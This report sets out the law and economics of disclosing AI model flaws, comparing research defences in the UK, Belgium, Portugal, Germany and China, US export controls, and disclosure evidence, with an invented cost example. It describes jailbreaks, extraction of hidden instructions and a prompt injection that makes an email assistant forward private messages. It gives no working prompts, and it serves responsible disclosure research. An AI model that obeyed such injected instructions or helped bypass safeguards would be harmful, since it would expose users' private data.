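| The server is there | Unauthorised access and damage |
| The developer is based there | Claims over contracts and trade secrets |
| A recipient lives there | What the recipient may keep, pass on or publish |

The countries compared below differ in what they forbid as well as in the protection they offer.

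| Country | Legal protection for good-faith research | Rule most likely to affect a report |
|---|---|---|
| UK | None yet; the government has promised a defence | Unauthorised access is a crime even with good motives |
| Belgium | Exemption from criminal liability | First notice within 24 hours; publication only with official consent |
| Portugal | Exemption from criminal liability | No unauthorised copying or breach of personal data rules |
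| Germany | None in statute; a 2024 draft lapsed | Bans on bypassing access protection and on some hacking tools |
| China | No comparable exemption | No publication before a fix, and very few permitted foreign recipients |

### The UK's promised defence

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has no defence for security research. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The maximum sentence is two years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person meant any harm.

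Access can be unauthorised even for someone with a valid account. In the *Allison* case (1999), the House of Lords held that an employee who was allowed to view some customers' accounts had no authority to view others. A prosecutor could argue that a developer consents to ordinary prompts but not to prompts that bypass its safeguards. *Van Buren* would block much of this argument in the United States, but British courts don't have to follow it. No UK court seems to have ruled on adversarial prompts.

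Publishing a vulnerability may also be an offence under section 3A, which prohibits supplying a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer misuse offence. This could cover a ready-made tool for stealing data from other people's AI assistants, but is unlikely to cover a general description of a jailbreak.

Campaigners have sought a research defence since 2020. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that a minister rejected one proposal in January 2025, saying that criminals could exploit it. The government changed its position that December, when security minister Dan Jarvis promised a defence that would let researchers "spot and share vulnerabilities". In May 2026 the government said the reform would be part of a National Security Bill.

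The details reported that month were much less generous. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which cited sources briefed on the plans, the defence would cover only scans of internet-connected systems. Researchers would lose its protection if they continued after spotting a flaw, even to confirm that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. Officials said only about 300 people held this accreditation, which is about 0.4 percent of the country's cyber security workforce.

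A defence like that would give AI testers almost no protection, because typing prompts into a chatbot isn't scanning and a single suspicious answer rarely proves a flaw. The reported plan also required researchers to conduct tests personally and didn't address tests that an AI agent runs for them.

The government is reportedly worried that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. A narrower defence could depend on what the person did, including whether they took data or demanded money. Accreditation identifies someone's profession, which is poor evidence of how they carried out a particular test. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that an accreditation requirement would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

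The National Cyber Action Plan of 9 December 2026 repeated the promise. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026) describes a legal defence for "cyber security companies" that test organisations' security. Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reports that the plan doesn't specify who would qualify or on what conditions, so it is unclear whether the restrictions reported in May will survive. The bill was still unpublished on the day of the launch, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026).

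For now, a UK researcher needs the system owner's written permission. British prosecutors can decide that prosecuting is not in the public interest, but a researcher can't know in advance that they will. The authorisation scheme for tests involving child abuse images, described earlier, is separate and doesn't change this.

### Conditions in Belgium and Portugal

Belgium introduced its exemption in 2023 and now includes it in the 2024 law that implements NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. The exemption covers offences such as hacking and intercepting communications. The researcher must:

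- act without fraudulent intent or any intent to harm;
- send a short notice to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium and the organisation responsible for the system within 24 hours of discovering a potential flaw;
- send both a full report within 72 hours of the discovery;
- do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm and report the flaw;
- publish nothing about it without the Centre's consent.

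Researchers need written agreement in advance before testing the systems of some sensitive public bodies, such as intelligence services.

These deadlines suit AI testing less well than website testing, because it may take days to tell a real flaw from an odd answer. The law refers to a *potential* vulnerability, so a researcher shouldn't wait for certainty. Saltmarsh spent a month testing and has told nobody, so in Belgium it would already have missed both deadlines.

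Portugal's exemption is in Decree-Law 125/2025, which took effect on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). It adds an Article 8-A to the cybercrime law and covers unauthorised access and data interception. The researcher must be looking only for flaws that they did not create, as Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research* explains. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* lists further conditions. The researcher must:

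- not seek economic advantage;
- not violate the protection of personal data;
- not use denial-of-service attacks, phishing, other social engineering, data theft or data alteration;
- act proportionately, without disrupting the service, copying data without authorisation or harming anyone;
- report the findings and keep them confidential while the process lasts;
- delete the data within 10 days of the fix.

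Sources differ on two conditions of Portugal's exemption. Infosecurity Magazine says researchers must report to the system's owner and the data protection regulator, but the decree also requires a report to Portugal's national cybersecurity centre. The decree bans economic advantage but allows ordinary professional pay. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* describes this as a ban on "improper financial gain", which sounds more compatible with bug bounties. A researcher who hopes for a bounty should get the owner's permission first instead of relying on the exemption.

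Both exemptions are from criminal liability. A developer can still close an account or claim that the researcher broke its terms of service.

### Whether AI flaws count as vulnerabilities

NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a technology product or service that a "cyber threat" can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly, as anything that could damage, disrupt or otherwise harm computer systems, their users "and other persons". Belgium uses these definitions, and a Portuguese court would probably look to them too, since Portugal's decree also implements NIS2.

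Prompt injection that steals a user's emails clearly fits the European definition. A jailbreak has a reasonable chance of fitting too, because someone could use it to harm a person even if every computer keeps running normally. That makes the definition more helpful for AI testers than CISA 2015, which focuses on protecting systems and the information on them. Discriminatory output is much more doubtful, because a hiring model that ranks candidates unfairly can do harm without anyone exploiting a weakness.

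Even a finding that qualifies may fail another condition. Suppose Saltmarsh had done its work in Lisbon:

- The jailbreak might qualify. Portugal bans social engineering, but that normally means tricking people, and Saltmarsh tricked a model.
- The hidden instructions are riskier, because saving them could count as unauthorised copying of data.
- The home addresses could take that part of the testing outside the exemption, especially if the staff had prompted for more.

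No Belgian or Portuguese court seems to have decided any of these points. A researcher can ask the national cybersecurity authority before testing, but should not treat its silence as approval.

### Germany's tool ban and stalled reform

Under section 202a of Germany's Criminal Code, a person who gains unauthorised access to specially protected data by overcoming its protection faces up to three years in prison. This offence fits most jailbreaks poorly because they get the model to write something new rather than give access to existing data. Extracting a model's hidden instructions is a harder case, because the instructions already exist and the developer has tried to protect them.

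Section 202c of Germany's criminal code also makes it a crime to prepare for such an offence by obtaining or distributing passwords, or programs whose purpose is to commit one. The maximum sentence is two years. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court reduced the risk for researchers by holding that a program that criminals could use is illegal only if its developer intended it for crime.

A good motive may do little to protect a tester, as the *Modern Solution* case shows. A German programmer found a password in a company's software, used it to open a database and discovered data on about 700,000 people. A court fined him €3,000 in January 2024, and an appeal court upheld the conviction that November. An AI tester who finds a password in a model's hidden instructions and tries it could face the same charge.

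In November 2024 Germany's Justice Ministry proposed that access would not be unauthorised if the researcher meant to find a security gap and tell someone able to fix it, and if the access was necessary for that purpose. The governing coalition collapsed the same month, and the draft lapsed. In 2025 the next coalition promised legal certainty for security research, but no exemption seems to have become law since. Industry figures told The Record that Germany's framework is less restrictive than the UK's, which may be true in practice even without the exemption.

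### What the EU asks of its members

Article 12 of NIS2 requires each EU country to name a cyber response team as its coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The team must contact the affected companies, negotiate disclosure dates and help people who report flaws. It must accept anonymous reports and work with other countries' teams when a flaw affects several countries. Each country must also have a national policy on coordinated disclosure.

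None of this creates a safe harbour. The directive's introductory text encourages countries to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but it isn't binding. A researcher in Germany can therefore use an official coordinator and still lack the legal protection that a researcher in Belgium has. The Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines apply to manufacturers and don't protect researchers.

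### China's 2021 rules

China's Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products took effect on 1 September 2021. They cover hardware and software, and apply to people who find, collect or publish vulnerabilities as well as to companies. These articles matter most for reporting:

- **Article 4** bans illegally collecting, selling or publishing vulnerability information.
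- **Article 7** requires a product's provider to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days.
- **Article 9(1)** bans publication before the provider has supplied a fix. A researcher who thinks earlier publication is necessary must consult the provider and go through the government.
- **Article 9(4)** bans publishing or supplying tools made specifically to exploit a flaw for harmful purposes.
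- **Article 9(7)** bans giving unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's provider.

Belgium also restricts publication, but a Belgian researcher who ignores the restriction mainly loses the exemption. In China, early publication itself breaks the rules. China's requirement to wait for a fix is particularly awkward for AI flaws that have no complete fix. It is unclear under the rules whether a filter that blocks the reported prompt would count as a fix, or whether a jailbreak is a network product vulnerability at all. A researcher in China should assume that a jailbreak is one until a Chinese lawyer advises otherwise.

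Companies take the reporting duty seriously because the ministry has acted on it. In November 2021 Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, to the US foundation that maintained it. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

This also affects researchers in other countries. If one of the four companies in Saltmarsh's case were Chinese, the report Saltmarsh sent it could reach the Chinese government within two days, possibly before the other three had blocked the jailbreak. Saltmarsh could reasonably notify the other three slightly earlier, and it should leave their results out of the Chinese company's report.

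Article 9 appears unchanged since 2021, but amendments to China's broader Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They added a provision on AI and raised some penalties, so older summaries may understate the possible fines.

### US export controls

Sending technical information abroad, even by email, can count as an export. The main US rules, the Export Administration Regulations, apply to exports from the United States and can also apply when US technology is sent from one foreign country to another. A wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

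The rules define *intrusion software* as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract data, change data, or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. They mainly control the systems that create, deliver or direct such software, and the technology for developing it. An ordinary jailbreak prompt is unlikely to be covered, but a platform that automatically builds and delivers attacks on other people's AI agents might be, so it is worth having a lawyer review one.

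Two exclusions protect most research:

- **Vulnerability disclosure.** The controls on intrusion software technology don't apply to reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. That covers a developer or CERT/CC. It doesn't automatically cover a friend, a customer or a co-author.
- **Published research.** Unclassified information that anyone can obtain and share without restriction is outside the rules. So is a manuscript sent to a foreign co-author with the intention of publishing it. There is also an exclusion for *fundamental research*, meaning research whose results the researchers intend to publish and are free to share.

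A researcher who signs a non-disclosure agreement may lose the second exclusion, because work whose results must stay secret may no longer be fundamental research. The exclusion for manuscripts doesn't cover sending a colleague a private archive of attack tools that will never appear in the paper.

Before sending anything the export rules still cover, a researcher should check whether the recipient's employer is on the US Entity List, which names organisations that face extra licence requirements. Several Chinese universities are on it. Sharing model parameters requires separate legal advice, because the US introduced controls on the most advanced ones in January 2025 but announced that May that it would not enforce them.

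### A report from London to Pittsburgh and Beijing

Suppose a researcher in London finds that a US company's email assistant forwards private messages when it reads a hidden instruction. She tested it only on accounts she created. She wants to report the flaw to CERT/CC in Pittsburgh and write a paper about it with a colleague in Beijing.

UK law applies to her testing because she was in London, and US law applies because the assistant runs on American servers. She owned the test accounts, but she doesn't control the company's systems. A safe harbour that authorises the testing would help in both countries. If she doesn't have one, a lawyer should review the first report before she sends it.

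She should report to the developer first, then ask whether it objects to involving CERT/CC, in Pittsburgh. She will probably not need an export licence to report to either one. The UK has its own export controls on intrusion software, but they include a similar exclusion for vulnerability disclosure.

*Beijing.* If US rules apply at all, their exclusion for manuscripts would probably cover a draft. The UK's exclusion covers information already in the public domain and has no equivalent wording about co-authors. She should therefore check that the draft contains no controlled technology, or wait until the findings are public.

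China's rules create the bigger problem. Her colleague may be free to receive the draft, but sending unpublished details back to London or emailing them to CERT/CC could break Article 9(7). The colleague could report directly to the US developer, because it is the product's provider.

Publication could also put the two authors in different positions. If CERT/CC publishes before a fix exists, the London researcher could publish too, unless that would break a promise to the developer. Article 9(1) could still prevent her colleague from publishing.

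The simplest solution is to keep the colleague out of the technical work until the developer has fixed the flaw and CERT/CC has published. Meanwhile, the two can work on parts of the paper that reveal nothing about the flaw, such as the review of earlier research. If the colleague has already helped to find the flaw, they should get advice on Chinese law before exchanging another draft.

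## Compare the legal exposure with the benefit to other defenders

If developers can block a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, reporting it probably helps other people far more than the legal risk hurts the researcher. But the researcher bears all of that risk and gets almost none of the benefit. Keeping quiet can therefore be the safest choice for a small group and one of the worst for everyone else.

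Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from ordinary software. There is very little data on how often AI researchers get into legal trouble.

### How often one attack works on several models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used freely downloadable models to develop strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. With several strings to choose from, they got GPT-3.5 to comply with 87 percent of requests, PaLM 2 with 66 percent and GPT-4 with 47 percent, but Claude 2 with only 2 percent.

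Those models are long out of date, but newer ones share weaknesses too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts (about 3 percent) succeeded, and the organisers found that successful attacks often worked on other models.

Some kinds of attack hardly transfer between models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 models and found it extremely difficult to make an image that jailbroke models it hadn't been designed for. Musser and colleagues point out that an attack or a fix may not work on every version of a model, even within one company.

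A researcher therefore has to test each model to know whether it is affected. Each extra commercial model adds legal risk, because testing it usually means breaking another set of terms. A researcher who has found a jailbreak on one model can avoid this by asking a coordinator or the other developers to run the remaining tests. Saltmarsh has already tested all four models.

### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

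The best-known study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how quickly companies fixed flaws before and after the public knew about them. At any given moment, a company that hadn't yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that immediate disclosure brought the fix forward by almost 29 days.

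Companies also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled, which is a reason to use a coordinator. The researchers suggested that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with companies and gave them useful analysis.

The raw data can give the opposite impression. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted data from the same research team for 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unfixed longer than privately reported ones. One likely explanation is that people reported the most serious flaws privately and companies fixed those first. The published estimate is more convincing because a statistical model can adjust for severity, while a simple plot doesn't.

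More recent figures come from Google Project Zero, which gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In 2022 it reported that companies had fixed 93 percent of the 376 flaws it found between 2019 and 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. This fits the idea that deadlines speed up repairs, but Project Zero had no comparison group without a deadline.

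*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* presents an economic model in which a company tends to take longer to fix a vulnerability than would be best for society, because it doesn't bear all of its customers' losses from an attack. A coordinator can correct this by setting a shorter deadline. In the model, giving the company more time doesn't always produce a better fix.

Legal pressure may also speed up fixes. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that companies released fixes faster when legislation put pressure on them.

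There seems to be no equivalent study of AI models. Such a study would be hard to do because a developer can add a filter without announcing it, so an outsider may not be able to tell when a vulnerability was fixed.

### What attackers learn

Disclosure also helps attackers. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that publishing a flaw made companies respond faster but increased the number of attacks.

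Attackers can now move very quickly. In July 2026, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber found a critical flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. The company says attackers were using the flaw less than two days after the fix came out. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) explains that WordPress had expected trouble and forced affected sites to update automatically.

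However, keeping a flaw secret doesn't necessarily stop attackers from using it. webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) describes a flaw in cPanel, a tool for managing websites, that attackers had reportedly been using since February. cPanel published its warning on 28 April. An industry source said someone had reported the flaw about two weeks earlier, and cPanel had at first replied that nothing was wrong.

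Many AI flaws have no complete fix, so publishing the exact prompt can help attackers for as long as some version of it works. Publishing the general method can still help other defenders. For example, a company that learns how hidden text can hijack an email assistant can require approval before the assistant sends messages.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs most websites. In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in it leaked before the fixes were ready.

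PHP's maintainers had known about part of the problem for two years. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit them. The security team made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix, and repeatedly stopped and restarted work. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz did so two weeks later.

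The PHP security team planned to publish its fixes on Thursday 22 October, but news of the flaws came out in several places at once two days earlier. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, mentions an anonymous forum post, a screenshot of an attack tool, a video, and a security company that publicly confirmed the flaws. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif published the video by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one person who spread the news hadn't known about the embargo.

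On Wednesday the software supplier Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, released it before the agreed time. PHP published its own fixes later that day, one day ahead of schedule. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study Chainguard's version while everyone else was still waiting for a fix. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified the decision, but Barnes (2026) argued in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports didn't hold up.

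Amazon's data partly supports the chief executive. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that attacks began four days before the fixes. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the public leak. If that is right, secrecy had already failed to keep the flaw from attackers. But mass activity began only after PHP released the fixes, so publication probably made the attacks much more common.

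The recorded damage was small relative to the number of attempts. By 28 October, the security company GreyNoise, which uses decoy servers to detect attacks, had counted 209,276 attempts to use the flaws and two successes, both by one attacker (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Attackers also hit real victims, compromising 24 firewalls and getting into a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026).

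Some of this applies to Saltmarsh:

- **Secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them.** Saltmarsh should give the working prompt only to the four developers and CERT/CC.
- **Other people may find the same flaw.** Saltmarsh can't assume that its jailbreak stays unknown if it says nothing.
- **Private knowledge doesn't guarantee a repair.** PHP's team had a good excuse for hesitating in 2024, but a deadline might have forced a decision.

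Millions of organisations have to install a PHP fix, and Greig reports an estimate that about half of vulnerable systems may never get one. The developer of a hosted chatbot, by contrast, can protect every user at once by changing its own servers, and attackers get no copy of the fix to study. Waiting for the developer is therefore more worthwhile than it is for PHP. A model that people have downloaded is more like an old copy of PHP, because the developer can't recall it.

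PHP also had a specific fault to fix, although its first attempt was incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the project had to issue another fix in November. By contrast, an AI developer may have to keep adjusting its filters as users find new wordings.

### How often researchers get into trouble

NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016) is the survey mentioned at the start, in which 60 percent of researchers said that possible legal action might deter them. It had 414 responses from security researchers. The survey measured fear of legal action, so it doesn't show that 60 percent had been threatened or would have stayed silent. Someone who is afraid to contact a company can publish instead. In the same survey, 92 percent said that they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, and those who had gone public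 mostly blamed poor communication.

No comparable survey of AI researchers seems to exist. Informal discussions behind the 2024 safe-harbour paper by Longpre and colleagues suggest that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something, then copy that person's approach. If so, one well-publicised ban could deter many other researchers, and a count of bans would not include them.

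| Event | What the public record shows for AI flaws | What nobody seems to have counted |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | A few examples, such as the Eurostar manager's remark about blackmail | Lawyers' letters that researchers quietly obeyed |
| Bans | Suspensions at several companies, including Midjourney's bans on Reid Southen | The share of researchers who lose an account |
| Lawsuits | No reported US suit by an AI developer against an independent researcher for publishing a model flaw from 2024 to 2026 | Disputes that settled before anyone filed a suit |
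| Convictions | No known US conviction for good-faith testing of an AI model | Investigations that ended without charges |

A record of no lawsuits doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If 300 independent researchers had published model flaws and none had been sued, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 percent per researcher, based on a common statistical rule that divides three by the number of cases. The record also mostly covers people willing to take the risk, who may have chosen safer projects than those who stayed silent.

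### Saltmarsh's four options

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the decision works and don't predict what a real report would cost or prevent. The example covers one year and makes these assumptions:

- Criminals who find the jailbreak themselves cause $5,000 of losses a month at each of the four companies. Once it is public, the losses rise to $50,000 a month.
- A developer blocks the jailbreak 45 days after a private report, or 15 days after immediate publication.
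- A legal dispute costs Saltmarsh $100,000. The chance is 1 percent for each developer that gets a private report, and 4 percent for each if Saltmarsh publishes without warning.
- A lawyer charges $1,000 to review a report to one developer and $2,000 for either of the wider options.
- In the coordinator option, all four developers get the report at once and publication follows after 45 days.

| Option | Losses still suffered | Losses avoided | Expected legal cost | Benefit minus legal cost |
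|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | $240,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One developer | $187,500 | $52,500 | $2,000 | $50,500 |
| Coordinator | $30,000 | $210,000 | $6,000 | $204,000 |
| Immediate publication | $100,000 | $140,000 | $18,000 | $122,000 |

The coordinator ranks first because all four companies block the jailbreak before most criminals hear of it. Tripling every legal cost wouldn't change the ranking. The next table shows that other assumptions matter much more. Its figures are benefit minus legal cost, in thousands of dollars.

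| Change to the assumptions | Silence | One developer | Coordinator | Immediate publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51 | **204** | 122 |
| The first developer immediately warns the other three | 0 | **208** | 204 | 122 |
| Developers act only after publication | 0 | −2 | 104 | **122** |
| Criminals already cause $50,000 a month at each company | 0 | 523 | 2,094 | **2,282** |
| Nobody can block the jailbreak | **0** | −2 | −1,896 | −2,178 |

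The second row depends on developers sharing reports with each other, which Longpre and colleagues found they rarely do. Coordinators may publish early when a company won't respond or attackers are already using a flaw, for the reasons given in the third and fourth rows.

The last row matters most for AI. Under these assumptions, the coordinator option becomes worse than silence if the jailbreak still works about a month after publication. If Saltmarsh and CERT/CC publish only the general method, and losses rise to $10,000 a month instead of $50,000, it becomes worse after about five months. Leaving out the exact prompt may therefore matter more than adding a few weeks to the deadline.

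The example counts only one year of losses and leaves out some benefits of publication, such as the chance that customers will stop using a risky product or that other researchers will find a better defence. Both simplifications make silence look better than it probably is, especially for a flaw that lasts for years.

### Who pays and who benefits

Saltmarsh would rank the options very differently if it counted only its own costs. Silence costs it nothing, the coordinator option costs an expected $6,000, and immediate publication costs $18,000. The people who avoid losses will never know that Saltmarsh helped them. The developers benefit too, but many don't pay for reports of jailbreaks.

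The staff only have to value a dollar saved by a stranger at about three cents of their own money to choose the coordinator over silence. But the average cost includes a 4 percent chance of a $100,000 bill, which could close an organisation with four staff, though a large university could treat it as a normal expense.

Commercial security companies can recover some of their costs. Searchlight Cyber told its paying customers about the WordPress flaw more than two days before the public knew, and it advertises that head start. A non-profit that wants to protect everyone equally has nothing similar to sell.

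### Statutory protection

A law could reduce the legal risk for every researcher, including those with no bargaining power. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) want Congress to include AI platforms in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would protect research on social media. They also want the Defense Department's bug bounty for AI models to cover unsafe behaviour as well as security flaws, which would pay researchers for some of the benefit they provide.

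They argue that voluntary promises aren't enough. Several companies had told them they wouldn't change their policies until the government required it. Since then, OpenAI has widened its programmes and HackerOne has published its AI safe harbour, so that prediction was too pessimistic for at least some companies. But a developer can withdraw a voluntary promise, and researchers with good contacts at a company still have an advantage over those without.

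Developers have several reasons to object:

- **More testing could cause more harm.** Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That goes too far. A careless tester can expose personal data or slow a service down, and a published attack reaches people who wouldn't have found it. A law can deal with this by protecting only testing that avoids such harm.
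- **Criminals could claim to be researchers.** As with voluntary safe harbours, this is a good reason to let developers suspend dangerous accounts at once, but a weak reason to refuse protection from lawsuits.
- **Companies could receive too many bad reports.** Since July, PHP's security team has worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, while publishing 15 confirmed flaws. AI tools are adding to the load. A law could protect people who send reports without requiring a detailed reply to each one.

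The case for a conditional law seems stronger than the case against it. Congress could block hacking and contract claims over testing that meets the conditions, and require a developer that sues anyway and loses to pay the researcher's legal fees. Fees matter because a small group can run out of money before it wins. If such a law cut the chance of a dispute under the coordinator option from 4 percent to 1 percent, Saltmarsh's expected cost would fall from $6,000 to $3,000.

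It is less clear how many more reports a law would produce. Belgium has had an exemption since 2023, but there seems to be no study of whether it increased reporting. Protection from lawsuits also wouldn't stop a company from banning a researcher. Congress would need a separate rule for bans, such as a right to a quick appeal.

### Indemnity and insurance

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms can require some users to indemnify the company. If a developer indemnified researchers, that could help them with claims the developer can't waive, such as one from a person whose address a chatbot leaked.

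A developer could reasonably refuse to cover unlimited costs from tests it didn't supervise. It would be more likely to agree to indemnify an approved project up to a fixed amount, excluding deliberate harm. A charitable funder could offer the same indemnity, and would be less likely to want control over publication.

Insurance can replace a small chance of a ruinous bill with a regular payment. The average cost remains, because premiums have to cover claims and the insurer's expenses. In the invented example, Saltmarsh might sensibly pay $6,000 for cover against a dispute with an expected cost of $4,000, because it couldn't survive the worst case.

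Professional liability insurance may cover a claim that the research was careless, and media liability insurance may cover defamation, but many policies exclude deliberate lawbreaking, contract claims or problems the customer knew about when buying the policy. Insurance generally won't pay criminal fines, and it can't restore a closed account. A research group should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers adversarial testing of other companies' AI systems.

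An insurer would probably exclude the month of testing Saltmarsh has already done, so insurance would not fully protect it. Before it sends the reports, Saltmarsh could ask its funders to set aside money for a lawyer. It could also ask the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which started in 2023 and helps pay for lawyers in some good-faith research cases, whether it covers jailbreaks.
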